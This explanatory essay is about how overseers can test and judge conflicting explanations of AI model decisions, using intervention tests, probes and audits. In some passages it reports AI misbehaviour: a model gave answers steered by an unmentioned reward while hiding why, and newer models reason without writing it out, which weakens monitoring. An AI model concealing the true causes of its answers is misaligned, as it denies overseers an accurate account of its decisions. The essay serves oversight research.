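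Mendi and Bent explain why a probe may agree with a model's stated reasons without independently confirming them. They trained probes to identify which kind of problem in a conversation called for the assistant to speak, such as a factual error or an undefined term. At the end of the reasoning, the internal activity matched the model's stated reason more closely than the correct one. But by then the activity also carried information about the text the model had just written, so the probes may have recovered the stated reason from that information. The agreement was much weaker before the reasoning began.

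A probe at the start of the reasoning has the opposite weakness, because the model may not have formed a reason yet. In the same study, a probe that predicted the decision itself scored 0.664 before the reasoning, compared with 0.631 for a prediction from the conversation text alone (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976. Mendi and Bent conclude that the decision took shape during the reasoning, which fits their test with filler. The high final score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may have written down its decision by then.

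Newer tools turn a language model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy describes the internal activity at a point in the text, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. Nothing requires the description to be true, but leaving out important information should make the activity harder to rebuild.

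In one experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after showing it a formula that rewarded even numbers. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number, so removing the formula had already shown that the answer depended on it. The tool's descriptions mentioned that even numbers were rewarded, but that information could have come from the prompt, much as Mendi and Bent's probes could have picked up the finished explanation.

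The researchers therefore changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt the activity from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activity. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. This is much better evidence than the description alone, because it shows that what the tool described affected the answer. However, the behaviour was brittle and the researchers used a toy setting.

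The descriptions also contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring words were more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the text, and an overseer would mostly want to rely on claims about what the model was thinking. They recommend using the tool to generate hypotheses and confirming those by other means.

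Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a different tool, the J++ lens, which reads individual concepts from a model's middle layers more reliably than two earlier versions. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

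### The case for reading stated reasons

None of this makes stated reasons worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested whether they help an observer predict what a model will do next. The observer, itself a language model, saw a question, the first model's answer, and a similar question in which at most two features had changed. It predicted the answer to the new question, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

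(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if an explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, the result would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, the results ranged from 11% to 37%. Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which used human observers as well as language models, also found positive results.

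An explanation might help just because it is sensible, whoever wrote it. To check this, the researchers swapped in explanations from other models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and the borrowed ones 31.7%. Self-explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks, but most of the benefit came from information another model could have supplied.

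Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. On the income task, changes to race, sex or age made such errors no more likely. This can be consistent with the hidden preferences in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, because a preference that shifts approvals by 3.7 points affects few individual decisions and so would hardly alter an average like this one. An overseer can therefore use stated reasons to learn roughly how a model decides, but needs targeted edits to find a small dependence on religion or race.

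These results also come from models that are no longer the newest, in settings where they had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, a factor's absence from the written reasoning will be even weaker evidence that it didn't affect the decision.

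## How should an overseer settle a disagreement?

An overseer with two conflicting explanations usually faces a practical decision, such as whether to approve a model, and can often make it without judging which explanation is better. Sarpong and Commey think it is usually ill-posed to ask which attribution is correct, because that amounts to asking which axioms someone prefers. A better question is whether a hospital's tag can trigger a flag, since anyone who can run the model can check.

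### A procedure in six steps

1. Write the concern as a claim about the model that a test could show to be false. "The model is biased towards one hospital" is too vague. "Adding this hospital's tag makes the model flag scans that it would otherwise pass" names the feature, the change and the outcome. Writing the claim down first also keeps the overseer from adjusting the concern to fit whichever explanation looks most convincing.
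2. Note which explanation bears on that claim. A counterfactual that changes only the tag bears on whether this flag depended on the tag, and a sufficient rule bears on whether the tag could be enough. An explanation that answers some other question may be true, but the overseer can set it aside.
3. Find the source of the conflict, such as different reference distributions or an interaction between features. This may end the dispute cheaply. Herbinger and colleagues, for example, don't count a difference between an explanation of one decision and an explanation of the whole model as a disagreement at all. It also helps in planning the test, because if the tag interacts with the medical signs, the test has to vary those signs too.
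4. Run an intervention test, which means changing chosen features, running the model again and recording whether the output changes. The result is a direct observation of the model, whereas every explanation is a summary of it. Change the suspect feature alone, then together with any others that might be enough to keep the output the same.
5. Repeat the test on other inputs, including some that received the opposite output. A feature that made no difference to one decision may determine the next.
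6. Record what remains unknown, including the features nobody tested, the edits that failed and the version of the model. Without that record, someone will sooner or later read "no effect in 300 scans" as "no effect".

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Four claims come up again and again in disputes about a feature, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it | What is only a hint |
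|---|---|---|---|
| This feature changed this outcome | Changing only this feature changes the output | Every other possible value of the feature leaves the output the same | A high importance score, or a counterfactual that also changes other features |
| It could decide alone | A guarantee, for every possible input, that this value fixes the output | One input with the same value and a different output | An anchor, or an output that stays the same when everything else is masked |
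| It never matters | A guarantee, for every possible input, that changing it leaves the output the same | One input whose output changes when only this feature changes | A score of zero, a rule that leaves it out, or many tests without a change |
| The model uses it in general | In a random sample, changing it alters the output more often than an agreed share | In a random sample, it alters the output clearly less often than that share | A high average score, or a strong association in the training data |

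When a decision is overdetermined, the first claim is false even if the feature was enough to produce the outcome, so an overseer should always test the second claim too. The third claim is the hardest to prove and the easiest to refute. Providers often want to make it, and the evidence they are most likely to have is a zero score.

The fourth claim means little unless it specifies a population and a share, such as "at least 5% of scans from other hospitals". Suppose adding the tag changes the output for 40 of 400 randomly chosen scans. The estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 13%. This supports a claim of at least 5%, but not one of at least 10%.

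For a language model, each of these tests needs many runs of both versions, because its answers can vary.

### The hospital tag, tested

The patient in the scan example has an opacity, a fever and the tag. SHAP ranked the tag first, but one abductive explanation contained only the medical signs. The overseer is concerned both that the tag changed this patient's outcome and that it can trigger a flag without proper medical grounds.

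The model reads only three yes-or-no features, so eight runs cover everything it can do.

| Medical signs | Output without the tag | Output with the tag |
|---|---|---|
| None | No flag | Flag |
| Opacity only | No flag | Flag |
| Fever only | No flag | Flag |
| Opacity and fever (this patient) | Flag | Flag |

Removing the tag from this patient's scan does not change the model's decision, which refutes the first claim. The model passes three kinds of untagged scan as healthy, and adding the tag makes it flag all three, which proves the second claim. The right-hand column shows that the model flags every tagged scan, so the tag alone is enough to produce a flag.

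The decision was therefore overdetermined, and the hospital has no reason to reverse it. But the model is unsafe to deploy, because at a hospital where every scan carries the tag, it would flag every patient, and urgent cases would wait in the same queue as healthy people. An overseer who stopped after removing the tag from one scan would have approved the model.

The hospital could also remove the tag from every scan the model has flagged so far and rerun them to see how many flags depended on it. If the developer strips the tag from all scans before the model reads them, only the middle column of the table applies, and this small model flags patients on medical grounds alone. A real network might have learned to recognise the hospital in other ways, such as by the type of machine, so the overseer should test the repaired system again.

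### How many inputs to test

Real scans differ in far more than three ways, so an overseer has to test a sample. Suppose changing a feature alters the output for a share p of inputs. The chance that none of n randomly chosen inputs shows the effect is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the overseer needs n to be large enough to make that chance small.

| Share of inputs affected | Inputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Inputs for a 99% chance |
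|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The number of tests in the 95% column is roughly 3 divided by the share. If 299 random tests find no change, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the feature matters for less than about 1% of such inputs. At a hospital that takes 100,000 scans a year, the feature could still affect almost 1,000 patients, so whether 299 tests are enough depends on how serious a wrong flag would be.

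These figures apply only to the population the sample came from. Suppose the overseer takes scans from a ward where 99% of patients have both medical signs, and compares each scan with and without the tag. The tag makes no difference for those patients, so 100 tests would all miss the problem 37% of the time. If the overseer instead adds the tag to scans that the model passed as healthy, the first test will reveal the problem. It therefore makes sense to use a random sample to estimate how common a dependence is, and a targeted sample to find out whether it exists.

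A feature with many possible values also requires several tests per input. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many when the overseer knows a limit L on how fast the output can change. If the output moves by at least ε somewhere within a range of width δ, it must differ from its original value over a stretch of about 2ε/L. Each random test lands in that stretch with a probability of about 2ε/(Lδ), so n tests detect the effect with probability

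1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If L = 1, the feature can change by 5%, and the effect is at least 1 percentage point, then one test has a 40% chance of detecting the effect and five tests have a 92% chance.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs. Those runs give near-certainty about every combination of small changes to the ten pixels. An overseer who only wants to know what happens when the whole watermark disappears needs one extra run per image, which is a good reason to write the claim narrowly. The limit L is also seldom known for a real network.

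### Why a vote among explanations is weak evidence

Running several methods and going with the majority would be a safeguard if the methods made independent errors. If five methods are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and even a unanimous vote is no more reliable than a single method.

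Common explanation methods are far from independent. Han and colleagues showed that eight of them all fit a simple model near the input, and Krishna and colleagues found that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad nearly always agree. The result of a vote can therefore depend on which methods are included. For the scan, the plain gradient and LIME with a narrow neighbourhood both give the tag a score of zero, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients both rank it first. A vote among the gradient, narrow LIME and SHAP would be two to one that the tag had no influence. If Integrated Gradients replaced narrow LIME, the vote would be two to one that the tag mattered most.

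Averaging the scores is no better, because the four methods measure different things. The tag's scores from the gradient, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and equal-weight LIME are 0, 5/24, 2/3 and 3/4. Their average, 0.41, doesn't correspond to any fact about the model. Averaging does make sense for repeated runs of one method, where it reduces random error in estimating a single quantity.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection to voting among AI agents. A majority vote can produce an answer without showing which evidence supports it or why the opposing claims failed. An overseer may later have to defend a verdict to a court or a hospital board, and saying that four out of five methods agreed would be a poor defence.

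### Training a model so that its explanations agree

A developer could also try to prevent disagreement in advance. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, train neural networks to minimise

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement,

where the disagreement is between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and λ sets how much it counts. They measure it with a mix of two correlations, one between the scores and one between the ranks.

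They tested this on three tables of data with six or seven features each. On California house prices, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96%. It also rose from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in the training. Random rankings would score 50%, so that is a large improvement. On another dataset, about electricity, the training reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

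Agreement would be worthless if the new training had made the explanations uninformative. To check, Schwarzschild and colleagues added noise features to the data and counted how often one of them appeared among the top five. They found that the explanations still separated useful features from useless ones. For LIME on the electricity data, a noise feature reached the top five in 9.1% of cases with the new training, compared with 11.8% with normal training and over 98% for random rankings.

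This check doesn't cover the overseer's main worry, which is that a model relies on a spurious feature such as the tag. A noise feature predicts nothing, so a model gains no accuracy by using it, but a spurious feature predicts the label very well in the training data. The researchers didn't plant a spurious feature to test whether the models still relied on it, or whether the explanations still revealed it.

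Training for agreement may therefore remove the disagreement without fixing its cause. If it produced a model that flagged every tagged scan and ignored the medical signs, all the methods would agree on the tag, and the model would be worse than before. The methods might also agree on the medical signs near typical scans while the tag still triggered flags elsewhere. Schwarzschild and colleagues themselves say that more agreement doesn't inherently make a model more interpretable.

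The method may also remove part of the cause of disagreement, because the models trained with it were closer to linear, and attribution methods disagree less on linear models. But greater linearity can't be the whole explanation, because agreement hardly improved when the researchers made models more linear with a standard penalty on large weights. The method also changes the model, so it can't settle a dispute about a decision that an existing model has already made.

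### Who chooses the explanation

A bank that has refused a loan has little interest in an explanation that helps the applicant challenge the refusal. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cases like this from cooperative ones, such as a developer looking for faults in their own model. They argue that because explanations are ambiguous, a provider with a stake in the outcome can pick a convenient one. The provider can choose the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and can defend nearly every choice as reasonable.

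Their experiments show how much room this leaves. In the German Credit data, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactuals under a common type of model. In a small artificial dataset with two groups of people, switching the reference from one group to everyone moved almost all the importance from one feature to the other. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP scores of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels, so an outsider would struggle to tell from the scores whether the model had learned anything.

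The choice of model is the easiest to overlook. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that gave the same predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the two models' top three features differed by at least one, and in 8.0% they had none in common. Sex might appear in the top three for a logistic regression but not for a boosted-tree model that made the same prediction, so an auditor relying on explanations could raise a concern about only the logistic regression. The paper attributes this to real differences between the models. A provider may have good reasons for choosing the boosted trees, but an overseer should know that the choice also affected the explanation.

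People with an interest in the outcome can also manipulate explanations, so an overseer should never clear a model based only on the provider's explanation.

One remedy is for a regulator or a contract to specify the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model version before anyone sees the decisions. The provider then can't pick whichever method suits it for each applicant. Sarpong and Commey's checklist of ten items to report with an attribution would be a good starting point for such a rule. But the provider still chooses the model, and can do so knowing which explanation method it will have to use. A rule can also require a bad method. If it required counterfactuals that change one feature at a time, no notice would mention the tag for patients like the one in the example.

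The stronger remedy is to give auditors query access, which lets them submit any input and see the output. Bordt and colleagues point out that auditors need this access even to check that an explanation has anything to do with the model. They argue that once auditors have it, the provider's explanations are useless, and auditors should ignore them and test the model directly. Auditors could, for instance, compare error rates between groups on a reference dataset they choose.

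Bordt and colleagues are right about explanations that the provider supplies. But explanations that examiners produce themselves can be useful, because examiners can test only the features they think of, and researchers have sometimes found unsuspected spurious features through attributions. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. They also say that researchers still need to establish how much query access can reveal.

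An examiner who also had the source code and training data could confirm that the provider computed its explanations as declared, retrain the model with other settings and look for spurious features in the data. Even then, according to Bordt and colleagues, the examiner couldn't single out one explanation as correct.

### Do conflicting explanations help people judge?

If an overseer can't resolve a disagreement between explanations, showing it to the people who use the model may still help, because explanations that all support the model's answer can make people too trusting. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged more of a language model's answers to be correct when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards, even though they earned a bonus for judging accurately.

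Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tested how seeing an opposing explanation affects people's over-reliance on a model. They asked 178 people to decide which of 20 hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a model that was wrong about eight of them. Some participants saw the model's prediction and the words that supported it. Others also saw a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported that. The study measured over-reliance by how often people agreed with the first model on the eight reviews it got wrong.

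Seeing a second model disagree significantly reduced people's over-reliance on the first. Simply seeing more information didn't help as much. People who saw the words for and against its decision from the first model alone relied on its mistakes significantly more than people who saw a second model disagree.

However, overall accuracy did not change significantly, so people probably rejected more of the right predictions as well as more of the wrong ones. Dissent seems to have made them more sceptical in general without helping them recognise which model was right. Reingold and colleagues also tested only one task, and their two explanations came from models that gave different answers. An overseer usually has two explanations of the same answer from the same model, and disagreement between those is a weaker reason to doubt the answer.

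Other work supports the idea that opposing arguments reduce over-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people relied less on wrong predictions after reading reasons why the AI might be mistaken. It proposes showing such reasons only when a user's trust is high. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two AIs argued opposite sides than after advice from one. Among people with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence rose more after advice from a single AI than after a debate (20.0% against 9.9%).

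But a persuasive argument can be a bad one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) asked people to judge debates about short mystery stories. Among the judges who gave written reasons, those who saw one debater use an argument designed around a cognitive bias sided with that debater 62% of the time (121 of 196). An overseer who shows a panel two explanations and asks which is more convincing faces the same risk. Having another AI judge may not help either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that weaker models, unlike people, lack the ability to correct themselves.

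*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to an overseer's situation, but also the smallest, with three participants. It presents a display that puts rules and three sets of attributions for one model side by side. The display showed conflicts that users would have missed with a single method. The participants, all specialists, found it useful for identifying influential features and for avoiding too much trust in the predictions. The one without a background in explainable AI found it harder to relate the rules to the attributions. The study is little more than an encouraging pilot, but it suggests that a clinician or judge would need help to interpret a conflict.

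Disagreement between explanations is therefore a useful warning, and these studies give an overseer reason to show it instead of reporting only a single score. None of them shows that people can tell from the explanations alone which features a model used.

### When a clean test is impossible

If the overseer can't query the model, the next best option is to write the tests and have the provider run them, with an auditor present and on inputs the provider hasn't seen beforehand. If the provider refuses, records of past decisions can still help. Bordt and colleagues mention that people affected by a system could pool the decisions and explanations they received. An overseer could then look for pairs of applicants who are alike in everything recorded except the suspect feature.

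Evidence from records is weaker because the two applicants may differ in ways that nobody recorded. Ravuru and Srivastava warn that screening existing examples for a pattern can pick up other differences between the examples instead. Their edits failed to confirm several patterns that had passed such a screening.

Building a copy of the model to test in its place is risky. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* found that models with the same predictions often rely on different features. When Bordt and colleagues tried counterfactuals from a boosted-tree model on a logistic regression, fewer than half worked.

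In other cases, the overseer can run the model but can't edit the input cleanly. Adding a feature is often easier than removing one, because erasing a tag from a scan leaves a gap to fill, while pasting one onto an untagged scan does not. If only removal will answer the question, the overseer can fill the gap in several ways and add the same kind of gap elsewhere as a control. A result that depends on the filling is not evidence about the tag. For physical markers, it may be simplest to take new scans with and without the marker.

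For text, the overseer can check each edit with code and a second language model, as Ravuru and Srivastava did. When several patterns occur together, a stricter version of their method removes one and keeps the others, which makes any change in the output easier to attribute.

Some features can't be tested by any of these methods. The signs of a patient's sex, for example, may be spread over an entire X-ray, so that no edit could change them without changing much else. The overseer can then compare error rates for men and women with similar diagnoses, which can reveal unequal treatment but not which part of the image caused it. If the records are inadequate for that comparison, the overseer should record the claim as unknown. When the model decides who gets urgent care, this uncertainty is a good reason to withhold approval until the provider supplies better evidence.
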